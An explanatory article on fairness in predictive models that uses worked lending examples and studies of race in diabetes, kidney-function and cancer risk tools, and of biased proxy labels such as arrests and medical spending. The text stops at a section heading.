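When the lender moved to a new region, questionnaire scores could drift or stability could fall. The same differences can exist between two groups of applicants in one region. A model trained on both groups may overestimate the outcome for one group and underestimate it for the other. These errors cancel in the average, so the lender won't notice them unless it checks each group separately.

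Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the protected attribute A is 0 for one and 1 for the other. Repayment is again Y := U + n, where U is financial stability and n has variance 1. U also has variance 1 within each group, and A has no direct effect on Y. The lender observes only the questionnaire score, P.

### Two reasons for a lower score

Suppose group 1 scores 1 point lower than group 0 on average. This may be because the questionnaire assumes a monthly salary, so that people paid weekly score a point lower than equally stable people paid monthly. Or the questionnaire may measure both groups equally well, and group 1 may really be 1 point less stable on average. In both cases, the questionnaire's random error has a variance of 1.

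| | Questionnaire reads 1 too low for group 1 | Group 1 is 1 point less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Average repayment, group 0 / group 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| Slope on P, model without A | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Average forecast for group 0, model without A | 0.22 too high | 0.22 too low |
| Average forecast for group 1, model without A | 0.22 too low | 0.22 too high |
| Weight on A when the model includes it | +0.5 | −0.5 |
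| Mean squared error, without A / with A | 1.56 / 1.50 | 1.56 / 1.50 |

With the biased questionnaire, the variance of P across all applicants is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, where the 0.25 comes from the gap between the groups. The covariance of P and Y is still 1, so the slope is 1 / 2.25 = 0.444. Members of group 1 score half a point below the overall average, on average, so their average forecast is −0.22, although both groups repay equally on average. If the lender approves everyone with an above-average forecast, it approves 64% of group 0 and 36% of group 1. If the model includes A, a member of group 1 gets a forecast half a point higher than a member of group 0 with the same score, and the lender approves half of each group.

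If group 1 really is less stable, the gap between the groups also adds 0.25 to the covariance, and the slope becomes 1.25 / 2.25 = 0.556. The model then attributes nearly half of the difference in scores to chance error in the questionnaire, so it overpredicts repayment for group 1. Adding A with a weight of −0.5 corrects this. A has no effect on repayment, but it stands in for the part of stability that the questionnaire misses. For example, an applicant from group 1 who scores 0 is a point above their group's average, and the best guess at their stability is −0.5, halfway between their score and that average.

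With the biased questionnaire, including A makes forecasts right on average for each group and gives equally stable applicants the same average forecast. When group 1 is less stable, these two aims conflict. The model without A still gives equally stable applicants the same average forecast, but its average forecast for each group is wrong. Including A corrects the group averages but makes the forecast for a member of group 1 half a point lower than for an equally stable member of group 0.

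A lender can't tell from the weight on A alone what caused it. Suppose the questionnaire scores group 1 d points too low, group 1 is g points less stable than group 0, and the questionnaire's reliability within each group is r. The weight on A is then r × d − (1 − r) × g. A positive weight could mean that the questionnaire underrates group 1 or that group 1 is more stable than group 0. If d and g are both 1 and r is one half, the weight is zero, and a lender might wrongly conclude that the questionnaire is fair.

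The formula also gives the effect of averaging several questionnaires. If group 1 is less stable, averaging four questionnaires with independent errors raises r to 0.8 and shrinks the weight on A from −0.5 to −0.2. If every questionnaire instead has the same bias, averaging them raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias.

### Diabetes risk with and without race

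In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained diabetes models on about 18,000 adults from an American health survey that includes laboratory tests. A model that used only age and body mass index (BMI) underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Adding race and ethnicity to the model largely removed these errors.

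The errors matter when a patient's risk is near 1.5%, the level above which patients typically benefit from screening. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 gets an estimate of 1.15% from the model without race, but almost 2% of such patients have diabetes. For a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, the estimate is 1.9%, but the actual rate is 1.3%. Without race, the model fails to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it, and recommends screening for about 9% of white patients who could expect to be worse off if screened.

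The survey results fit two explanations. Ethnicity may be a proxy for whatever raises the risk beyond age and BMI, as in the lending example where one group differs in the unmeasured cause. Or a given BMI may correspond to different amounts of body fat in different groups, which would make BMI a biased measure like the questionnaire.

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used the same survey and added ten features, including waist size, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance and access to food. Even with these features, the model without race was wrong about each group. Income and insurance are themselves rough proxies for how people live, so race would still account for some of the difference between groups.

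*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) found the same direction of error in a separate set of 477,558 patients, where a model without ethnicity underpredicted diabetes for Asian and Black patients. Of these patients, 2.1% were Asian, 1.6% were Black and 94.3% were white. In the lending example, suppose the less stable group makes up 2% of applicants instead of half. A model without A then makes forecasts that are on average 0.49 too high for that group and 0.01 too low for everyone else. Its overall mean squared error is 1.505, compared with 1.5 for a model that includes A, so a lender that looked only at overall error would see almost no reason to include A.

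Correct risk estimates don't equalize other measures of fairness. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that when the model included race, 93% of Asian patients but only 76% of white patients were above the screening threshold. Among people who had diabetes, 1.7% of white patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients fell below it. Equalizing those rates at 0.7% would require risk thresholds of about 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Some low-risk white patients would then get unnecessary tests, and some high-risk Asian patients would not be tested.

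### When a wrong risk changes a decision

Coots and colleagues found that using race improved the diabetes predictions far more than it improved patients' outcomes. They value detecting a case at 70 times the cost of a screening, so screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%. Failing to screen the Asian patient with a risk of almost 2% loses about 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 times the cost of a screening, or $40 if a screening costs $100. Screening the white patient loses only about $9.

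Most patients gain nothing from the use of race, because their risk is far enough from the threshold that the recommendation stays the same. This was true of 84% of Asian patients, 93% of white patients, 96% of Hispanic patients and 97% of Black patients. The average gain was about $1.50 per person overall, nearly $8 for Asian patients, $1.60 for white patients and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic patients. These amounts assume that detecting a case is worth the same in every group.

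*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) later reported similar results for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Between 95% and 98% of people would receive the same recommendation with or without race. For cardiovascular disease, the benefit of including race was equivalent to about two more correctly treated patients per 10,000 people, on top of the 388 that the model without race already achieved. The researchers calculated the race-free risks by averaging existing models' predictions over race, and assumed those models were right. A new model built without race might do better, especially with extra features that correlate with race.

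Errors do more harm when treatment is rationed. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could get statins, instead of the usual 7.5%, the benefit of including race would equal that of correctly treating about 80 patients per 10,000 Black people. People wrongly denied statins would then have risks well above the level at which treatment starts to help. Transplant organs are rationed, which is one reason the dispute over race in kidney tests has been so heated.

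### A noisier proxy for one group

Now suppose the two groups are equally stable and have the same average score, but the questionnaire is less reliable for group 1, perhaps because it is poorly translated. Its random error has a variance of 1 in group 0 and 4 in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, which is also the best slope | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean squared error with the best slope | 1.5 | 1.8 |
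| Share with a forecast above 1, separate slopes | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Share with a forecast above 1, one shared slope | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Share who actually repay more than 1 above average | 24% | 24% |

Adding A alone to the model has no effect here because the groups have the same averages. The model needs a separate slope for each group. A single shared slope (0.286) gives high scores too little weight in group 0 and too much in group 1, so most approvals go to group 1, often because of lucky answers. Separate slopes make the forecasts correct in both groups, but group 1's forecasts then stay close to the average, so few of its members get above a high cut-off. With a lower cut-off of −1, the lender would instead approve more of group 1 (99%) than of group 0 (92%).

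The lender could approve 7.9% of both groups by lowering group 1's cut-off to 0.63. Approved members would then repay 0.83 above average in group 1 and 1.32 above average in group 0. The lender would still be worse at identifying stable members in group 1 than in group 0. The only way to close that gap without making forecasts worse for group 0 is to measure group 1 better. For example, averaging four independent questionnaires for each member of group 1 would reduce the error variance from 4 to 1. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) cites earlier work by Chen, Johansson and Sontag that also concluded that unequal noise may call for more data.

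### Family history of cancer

A family history of colorectal cancer is a proxy for inherited risk. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested whether this proxy works equally well for Black and white Americans, using records on 77,836 adults in twelve southern and nearby states, 69% of them Black. Black participants developed colorectal cancer slightly more often than white participants (1.5% vs. 1.3% over ten years), but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more didn't know whether they had one (7.2% vs. 4.4%).

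A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among white participants but by 0.98 among Black participants, for whom it had no predictive value. A model that omitted race multiplied the odds by 1.26 for everyone with a reported family history. It underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for white participants.

Zink and colleagues then added race and let the weight on family history differ by group, which made the predictions more accurate for both groups. Black participants' share of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. But the model barely improved at distinguishing Black participants who would get cancer from those who wouldn't, with the AUC rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Including race let the model ignore their uninformative answers about family history, but it didn't add the missing information about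 their relatives.

Zink and colleagues attribute the difference partly to under-reporting among Black participants, but a rough calculation suggests that under-reporting alone can't explain most of it. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants really have a family history, it multiplies their risk by 1.74, and the records miss some of them at random. Everyone recorded as having a family history would still have one, as would only about 2.7% of those recorded as having none. The estimated factor would fall only to about 1.71, or to about 1.60 if 17% had a family history. False reports of a family history, such as a relative's other cancer reported as colorectal, could weaken the link much more.

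Chance may also have played a part, since the 95% confidence interval for white participants runs from 1.25 to 2.38. But the result held when Zink and colleagues added education, income and insurance, and when they treated the "don't know" answers differently. The case for including race in this model doesn't depend on the explanation, because the predictions improved either way. Zink and colleagues caution that including race may not help elsewhere, for example when the recorded outcome is biased.

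### Records that omit one group's history

Missing records can also make the group with more complete records look worse. American government agencies hold medical claims for people with public insurance but often have none for people with private insurance. A count of zero mental health visits may therefore mean that a person had no visits or that the agency never received the records.

Suppose an agency wants to predict which children the authorities will later remove from their families. The risk is 30% if a parent has had mental health treatment and 10% otherwise. The records include every treated parent with public insurance but only half of those with private insurance.

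| | Publicly insured | Privately insured |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 100 | 100 |
| Families with a treated parent | 20 | 20 |
| Later removals | 14 | 14 |
| Families flagged because of recorded treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Later removals among flagged families | 6 | 3 |
| Flagged families with no later removal | 14 | 7 |

Both groups have the same risk, but the agency flags twice as many publicly insured families as privately insured ones. An audit of only the flagged families would find nothing wrong, because in each group 30% of them later have a child removed. A model that also used insurance type could raise its estimate for privately insured families without a record from 10% to 12.2%, but it still couldn't identify which of them had a treated parent.

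Akpinar and colleagues prove that under-reporting a feature shrinks its weight in a linear model and shifts weight to correlated features, much as noise in the questionnaire left extra weight on income. They find that at high cut-offs, the group with more missing records is usually selected less often. The reverse can happen when the under-reported feature is negatively correlated with others that also raise the forecast. For example, visits to paediatricians and visits to doctors for adults both indicate poor health, but few people make both. In complete records the two features partly offset each other, so under-reporting one can make the forecasts more spread out.

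In experiments on census data, Akpinar and colleagues hid education or working hours for women only, then for men only. The group whose data they hid appeared less often among the highest predicted incomes, and the effect grew as they hid more.

They also built a model from a county's records of newborns, similar to the one used by Hello Baby, a programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that offers voluntary support to families at high risk of having a child removed. When they erased behavioural health records for all mothers without Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, the model selected families on Medicaid about 10% more often. It also selected Black families more often, partly because more Black mothers in the county had Medicaid. The original records were probably already incomplete for privately insured families, so the full effect may be larger.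 Hello Baby offers help to the families it selects, but the same distortion in a tool that triggers investigations would subject poorer families to more investigations.

Deleting the incomplete features did not reliably remove the differences between groups. In the county data, it reversed the gap between insurance groups but increased the selection of Black families when the model selected fewer than about 7% of families overall. In another test, on criminal records, training a model only on people with at least one recorded prior conviction recovered the correct weights but widened the gap between groups. With the correct weights, the model relied fully on the conviction count, which was often wrongly zero, whereas ordinary training had shifted some weight to other features.

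The researchers' own method corrects the weights and then replaces each recorded zero with the average true value among people in the same group who have a recorded zero. In the invented example, one in nine privately insured families without a record has a treated parent, so the replacement value for that group is 1/9. In the test on criminal records, the method greatly reduced the gap with no visible loss of accuracy. It requires an estimate of how often records are missing in each group, and the researchers' estimate assumes that records within a group go missing at random.

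### The dispute over race in kidney tests

In most of these examples, nobody has measured the cause, so it's impossible to check whether the proxy differs between groups at the same level of the cause. Kidney function is an exception because doctors can measure the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, by infusing a substance and tracking how quickly the body clears it. This is impractical for routine care, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

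At the same measured GFR, Black Americans have more creatinine in their blood on average than other Americans. Estimates based on creatinine therefore tend to understate their kidney function, as the biased questionnaire understated group 1's stability. American laboratories used to correct for this by raising the GFR estimates for Black patients by about 16%.

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) traces the adjustment to a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle, and reports critics' objection that such corrections generally lack a sound scientific basis. Race is a social category that includes people with very different ancestry. Opponents also worry that putting race in a formula encourages doctors to treat it as biology. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor et al., 2023) describes both this concern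 and the opposing one, that leaving race out makes predictions worse for minority patients.

The adjustment could also delay care. American patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get an adjusted estimate of about 21 and have to wait to start. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

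In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended an equation for estimating kidney function that does not use race, and from July 2022 transplant centres had to recalculate Black candidates' waiting times. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) followed 274 eligible candidates at one centre. The centre credited 109 of them with an average of 2.7 extra years of waiting time. Another 104 got no extra time because the necessary laboratory records were missing.

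The developers of the American equations compared three versions with measured GFR in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| With race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Same equation with the adjustment for race deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

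The new equation underestimates kidney function in one group and overestimates it in the other by nearly the same amount, as the lender's model did with its predictions when the questionnaire was biased and A was missing. For Black participants, measured function was about midway between the estimates from the old and new equations. These results are weak evidence of how many years of waiting time transplant candidates wrongly lost because of the old equation, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

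Other studies differ on the size and even the direction of the error. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found six studies that had tested equations on Black participants. Equations with race tended to overestimate their kidney function. The largest underestimate, 12.3, came from removing the race adjustment without refitting the equation.

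Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old equation, arguing that it led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. He also cites projections that the new equation would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults. The comparison with measured GFR partly supports Williams, since the old equation had the smaller gap between groups, although it still made errors.

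A broader reply to the objection is that a predictor doesn't have to be a cause. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), by the economist Charles Manski, rejects the claim that doctors must show that race has a causal link to illness before using it to predict illness. In this view, race should be included in a risk estimate if it makes the estimate better, though knowledge of a patient's DNA and environment might one day make race irrelevant. The lending model supports this view on accuracy, but whether using A is permissible is a separate question.

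For creatinine, much of what race was a proxy for may be genetic variants. Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025), in *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*, studied 18,979 Americans with both African and European ancestry and no recorded chronic kidney disease. Creatinine rose with the share of African ancestry. The strongest genetic link to creatinine was near GATM, a gene for an enzyme that helps make creatine, which the body turns into creatinine. One variant there has a frequency of 41% in people of African ancestry and 0.1% in people of European ancestry. After the researchers accounted for ten variants, ancestry no longer had a significant link with creatinine.

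They chose those ten variants partly because their frequencies differ so much between the two ancestries. Together, the variants may therefore act as a measure of ancestry in general, and the test may overstate how much the variants themselves explain. But the finding shows that a single adjustment for race is crude. At a frequency of 41%, about a third of people would carry no copy of the main variant (0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35), yet the old equation raised their estimates by 16%, the same as for carriers. The muscle explanation has less support. Sharma and colleagues note that including height and weight in the equation didn't reduce the effect of race.

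KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of American medical specialties and institutions have given up race-based tools. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and several pharmacy organizations called for race-free GFR estimates in decisions about medication. If such an estimate is too low, a patient may get too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.

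Equations can leave race out with less error if they add a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Race-free equations that use both markers have smaller differences in error between Black and other patients than those that use creatinine alone. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, tested this approach on 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease in England. The race-free equation with both markers gave estimates within 30% of measured GFR for 94.9% of patients, compared with 88.0% for the creatinine-only equation.

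Cystatin C costs about £3.80 a test, compared with £0.43 for creatinine, and it needs careful calibration. One manufacturer's test gave results that were too high, and correcting them raised the share of accurate estimates from 72.5% to 89.5% for an equation using cystatin C alone. Only 60 of the patients were Black and 66 South Asian, and Lamb and colleagues call for more research to find the most accurate equation for both groups in England.

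## Can adding a feature make a model worse at its real aim?

In the diabetes and kidney examples, researchers could compare predictions with laboratory measurements. But courts and hospitals often have only a proxy label, such as arrest in place of offending. When a model is trained on a proxy label, adding a feature can improve its predictions of the label while worsening its predictions of the real outcome.

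*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) challenges the common practice of giving a model every available feature. Defenders of the practice reason that a useful feature improves predictions and that training will ignore a useless one. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), Nyarko says that under this view even sunspots, shoe size and the price of coffee would belong in a model if they predicted reoffending. The reasoning holds when the recorded outcome is the one the model is meant to predict, but with a proxy label, a feature may improve predictions of the label only because it predicts the label's errors.

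### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

American judges often use a score for the risk an arrested person poses to the public to help decide whether to detain them. The models behind these scores learn from later arrests and convictions, since nobody has a record of all offences. But the chance that an offence leads to an arrest depends on where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where police were concentrated in certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people delivering drugs. Another study used mobile phone data to estimate speeding, and found that neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding got different numbers of tickets.

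Their simulated model has five variables. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B0 and B1 are past and future criminal behaviour, and R0 and R1 are past and future arrests (A0 and A1 in the paper). The equations are:

- B0 := βZ + chance, and B1 := βZ + chance
- R0 := αZ + γB0 + chance, and R1 := αZ + γB1 + chance

Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. The chance terms for past and future behaviour have a covariance of δ, because people who have offended before are more likely to offend again. The court knows Z and R0 and trains its model to predict R1, but wants to know B1.

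Suppose the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour (β = 0), and α, γ and δ are all 0.4.

### Why policing predicts arrests and behaviour in opposite directions

Past arrests are a collider, because both policing and past behaviour affect them (Z → R0 ← B0). If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, since fewer offences lead to the same record there. In the model, among people with the same R0, each extra unit of policing lowers the best estimate of past behaviour by 0.19. Past and future behaviour have a covariance of 0.4, so the estimate of future behaviour falls by 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.076.

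The forecast of future arrests rises instead, because an extra unit of policing directly adds 0.4 to R1 and the lower expected offending subtracts only 0.03 (0.4 × 0.076). A model trained on arrests therefore gives policing a weight of +0.37, while one trained on behaviour would give it −0.076.

### The two errors, worked by hand

The paper's supplement gives formulas for the covariances. With β = 0 they are:

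- Cov(Z, R0) = Cov(Z, R1) = α = 0.4
- Cov(R0, R1) = α² + γ²δ = 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224
- Cov(R0, B1) = γδ = 0.16
- Cov(Z, B1) = 0

Since each outcome has a variance of 1, the mean squared error of a forecast Ŷ is 1 − 2 × Cov(Ŷ, outcome) + Var(Ŷ).

A model trained on past arrests alone learns Ŷ = 0.224 × R0, which has a variance of 0.224² = 0.050. Its mean squared error is 1 − 0.050 = 0.950 for arrests and 1 − 2 × 0.224 × 0.16 + 0.050 = 0.978 for behaviour.

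When the model also includes policing, the weight on R0 becomes (0.224 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.076. The weight on Z is (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.370. The variance of the forecast is 0.076 × 0.224 + 0.370 × 0.4 = 0.165, so the error for arrests falls to 0.835. The error for behaviour rises to 1 − 2 × 0.076 × 0.16 + 0.165 = 1.14.

The table gives the square roots of these errors, along with those of models trained on behaviour itself.

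| Features | Trained on | Error on arrests | Error on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (predict the average) | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Past arrests | Arrests | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| Past arrests and policing | Arrests | 0.914 | 1.068 |
| Past arrests | Behaviour | – | 0.987 |
| Past arrests and policing | Behaviour | – | 0.985 |

The model that includes policing predicts behaviour less accurately than a court that assumed everyone was average. It also ranks people less accurately than the model with past arrests alone: its forecasts have a correlation of 0.03 with future behaviour, compared with 0.16. Policing would be useful to a model trained on behaviour, which could use it to correct the arrest record. But this model is trained on arrests, so it uses policing to predict where the police will make arrests.

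The extra error is uneven across neighbourhoods. Where policing is one standard deviation above average, residents behave like everyone else, but their past arrests average 0.4. The model that uses only past arrests overestimates their future behaviour by 0.224 × 0.4 = 0.09 on average. Adding policing as a feature increases the overestimate to 0.40.

### When to leave a feature out

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result, their Theorem 1. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label, X the features already in the model and Z the one under consideration. Ŷ(X) and Ŷ(X, Z) are the best forecasts of Y′ without and with Z. Adding Z then changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

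E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ(X, Z), Y | X)].

The first two terms sum to the improvement in predicting the proxy label, which is never negative. Here that improvement is added to the error, because a forecast that varies more has more error unless the extra variation follows the true outcome. The last term measures whether the extra variation does so. In the arrest model, the improvement on arrests is 0.950 − 0.835 = 0.115. The covariance is 0.370 × (−0.064) = −0.024, so the last term adds 0.047, and error rises by 0.162 in total.

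If the label were perfect, the covariance would equal the improvement, and adding Z would reduce the error by exactly that amount. Defenders of the kitchen sink approach, which uses every available feature, have this case in mind.

The theorem gives a simpler rule for a single feature Z that enters the forecast with a constant weight. The rule is to exclude Z if, among cases with the same X, it correlates with the true outcome and the proxy label in opposite directions, or if it correlates with the label but not with the true outcome.

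Meeting the rule is sufficient but not necessary for a feature to do harm. The theorem implies that Z helps only if its covariance with the true outcome, given X, has the same sign as its covariance with the label and is more than half as large. In the arrest model, the signs are opposite only when β is below about 0.09, but leaving out policing gives a lower squared error for β up to about 0.38.

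An analyst can check how Z correlates with the label, because both are recorded, but Z's correlation with the true outcome depends on something nobody has recorded. The next table compares two versions of the arrest model in which γ and δ are 0.4. Both produce the same joint distribution of policing, past arrests and future arrests.

| | Policing affects only arrests | Neighbourhood also affects behaviour |
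|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of Z on arrests (α) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Effect of Z on behaviour (β) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Error on arrests, without Z / with Z | 0.975 / 0.914 | 0.975 / 0.914 |
| Error on behaviour, without Z / with Z | 0.989 / 1.068 | 0.943 / 0.861 |

A court should leave policing out of the model in the first version and include it in the second, but nobody could tell from arrest data, however much they had, which version is true.

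### Why random errors in the label are harmless

The problem disappears if the label is Y′ = Y + S, where S is random error independent of all the features. The best forecast of the label is then the best forecast of the true outcome plus the average error, whichever features the model uses. Adding Z can't make the forecast of Y worse, because no feature predicts S. If clerks mistype amounts at random, for example, the lender's repayment records will be noisier, but the lender has no reason to drop any features.

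A label can miss most cases without changing how the model ranks people. If police arrested 30% of offenders in every neighbourhood and no one else, each forecast would be 30% of the true risk. The ranking can become wrong when that percentage varies with a feature or with something correlated with it.

### Felony arrests with simulated offending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then analyzed records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests. A second model also used whether the latest arrest took place in a high-policing area, meaning a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

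The records don't show who went on to offend, so the researchers simulated it. They set the log-odds of a future offence at

−1 − age/100 + ½ × past arrests + ρ × high-policing area,

and varied ρ from −2 to 2. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, this gives a 43% chance of offending outside the high-policing areas. Inside them, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

The model without location ranked future offenders better when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was positive enough. The case for dropping location therefore depends on the sign of ρ. The collider argument gives a reason to expect a negative value, since the same record implies fewer offences where there are more police. But police may patrol more where there is more crime, and a district can have many arrests because it has many offences. The study takes its features and rearrests from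 real arrest records, but these can't show whether ρ is negative or positive.

Courts could look for a better label instead. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, recommends placing more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear in court. But people can miss a hearing without being dangerous, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) lists failure to appear alongside rearrest as a proxy for new criminal activity. Courts could also predict only arrests for violent crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) objects that such arrests are rare, which makes a model hard to train, and that arrest is an imperfect measure of violent crime too.

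### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

The second case study has a better measure of the real outcome. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex medical needs. Many of these scores predict future medical spending. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that one such tool was less likely to select Black patients than equally sick white patients, because white patients had better access to care and so cost more.

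Obermeyer and colleagues released synthetic data that imitate the original patient records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used these data to train two models of future spending. The full model had 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending and demographics. The smaller model had 128, all about current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

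The smaller model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size tested, up to about 20,000 places, and also selected more Black patients. If two patients are in equal health now, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but the higher spending may reflect good insurance or a nearby clinic.

The comparison removes 22 predictors at once, so it doesn't show which of them caused the harm. Chronic diseases are also an imperfect measure of need, because the records include only diagnosed diseases. If patients with poor access to care have more undiagnosed diseases, the study probably understates their need.

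### Adding race to a model with a biased label

In the earlier diabetes example, adding race to the models corrected their errors for each group. When the label is a proxy, adding group membership can make such errors worse. Suppose two equally large groups are equally healthy, but members of group 1 spend 1 unit less than members of group 0 with the same need. The model uses a symptom score that measures health equally well in both groups and has a reliability of one half, like the lender's questionnaire.

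| | Without group membership | With group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on spending | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Mean squared error on need | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Forecast of need, group 0 | 0.5 too low | Correct on average |
| Forecast of need, group 1 | 0.5 too low | 1 too low |

If the model leaves out group membership, its forecasts are too low by the same amount for everyone, so the sickest patients in both groups still rank first. Adding group membership causes the model to rank members of group 1 below equally sick members of group 0.

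Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, found this pattern in the synthetic data, which cover 48,784 patient-years. They trained a model to predict medical spending without using race. At the same risk score, white patients spent more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as a feature roughly equalized spending at each score but widened the gap in chronic conditions. An auditor who checked only the spending forecasts would have concluded that the model had become fairer.

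The paper also gives a graphical test for label bias. When the true outcome causes the label, as illness causes spending, the label is unbiased if group membership affects it only through the true outcome. Spending fails this test because race also affects it through access to care. When the label comes before the outcome, as blood pressure comes before a stroke, group membership must instead affect the outcome only through the label.

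An unbiased label of the first kind can help show that a model is unfair. If two groups have different average labels at the same score, their true outcomes at that score must also differ in some way. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because a noisy label can hide one. In simulations with 10,000 cases each, Mhasawade and colleagues found a smaller gap with the noisier of two unbiased labels. Their method needs at least one label that an analyst already trusts, and they leave open how to detect bias without one.

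### Modelling how the label arises

Dropping a feature prevents a model from using it in the wrong direction, but also discards information it could provide about the true outcome. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes keeping the feature and modelling the label's errors. Its Bayesian measurement model treats behaviour as an unobserved variable and includes equations for how behaviour and policing produce arrests. The analyst supplies a range of plausible values, called a prior, for each unknown effect, and the data narrow these ranges where they can.

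Mikhaeil and colleagues tested this on the same simulated arrest system. The measurement model predicted behaviour better than both arrest models at every value of β they tried, and almost as well as a model trained on behaviour itself. Both arrest models' errors were related to neighbourhood, but the measurement model's were not. Removing policing from the measurement model reduced its accuracy only slightly but brought back the neighbourhood bias.

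These results depended on unusually good priors for β and γ, centred on the true values with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Arrest data can show the total effect of neighbourhood on arrests, α + βγ, but not how much of it comes from policing and how much from behaviour. The total is 0.4 in both versions in the table, for example. When Mikhaeil and colleagues supplied wrong values for β, the predictions became biased by neighbourhood again. They acknowledge that nobody may know enough about crime to set these values, and recommend trying a range of them to see how much the predictions change.

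Diabetes is a more promising case, because surveys with blood tests show how many people have the disease without knowing it. Among Americans with diabetes, about 29% of those without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with it. If 14% of both groups had diabetes, a perfect model of diagnosis would predict diagnosis rates of 9.9% for the uninsured and 11.8% for the insured. Adding insurance status would make the model better at predicting diagnosis but make uninsured people look healthier than they are.

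Mikhaeil and colleagues trained models on reported diagnoses from a national health survey and checked the predictions against the survey's blood tests. Adding insurance status lowered the risk estimates for uninsured people, which were already too low, but did not change overall accuracy. A measurement model using the 29% and 16% figures came close to the observed rates for both groups, yet raised overall accuracy only from 85.8% to 86.2%. As in the earlier diabetes studies, overall accuracy reflected little of the difference between groups.

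Analysts don't always have such figures. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) tries to estimate a label's bias from other measurements. In one test, the researchers added a known bias to hospital spending data and used five indicators of physical and mental health to estimate its size. The estimate was accurate, but the method relies on the indicators being free of the same bias.

### Choosing features when the label is biased

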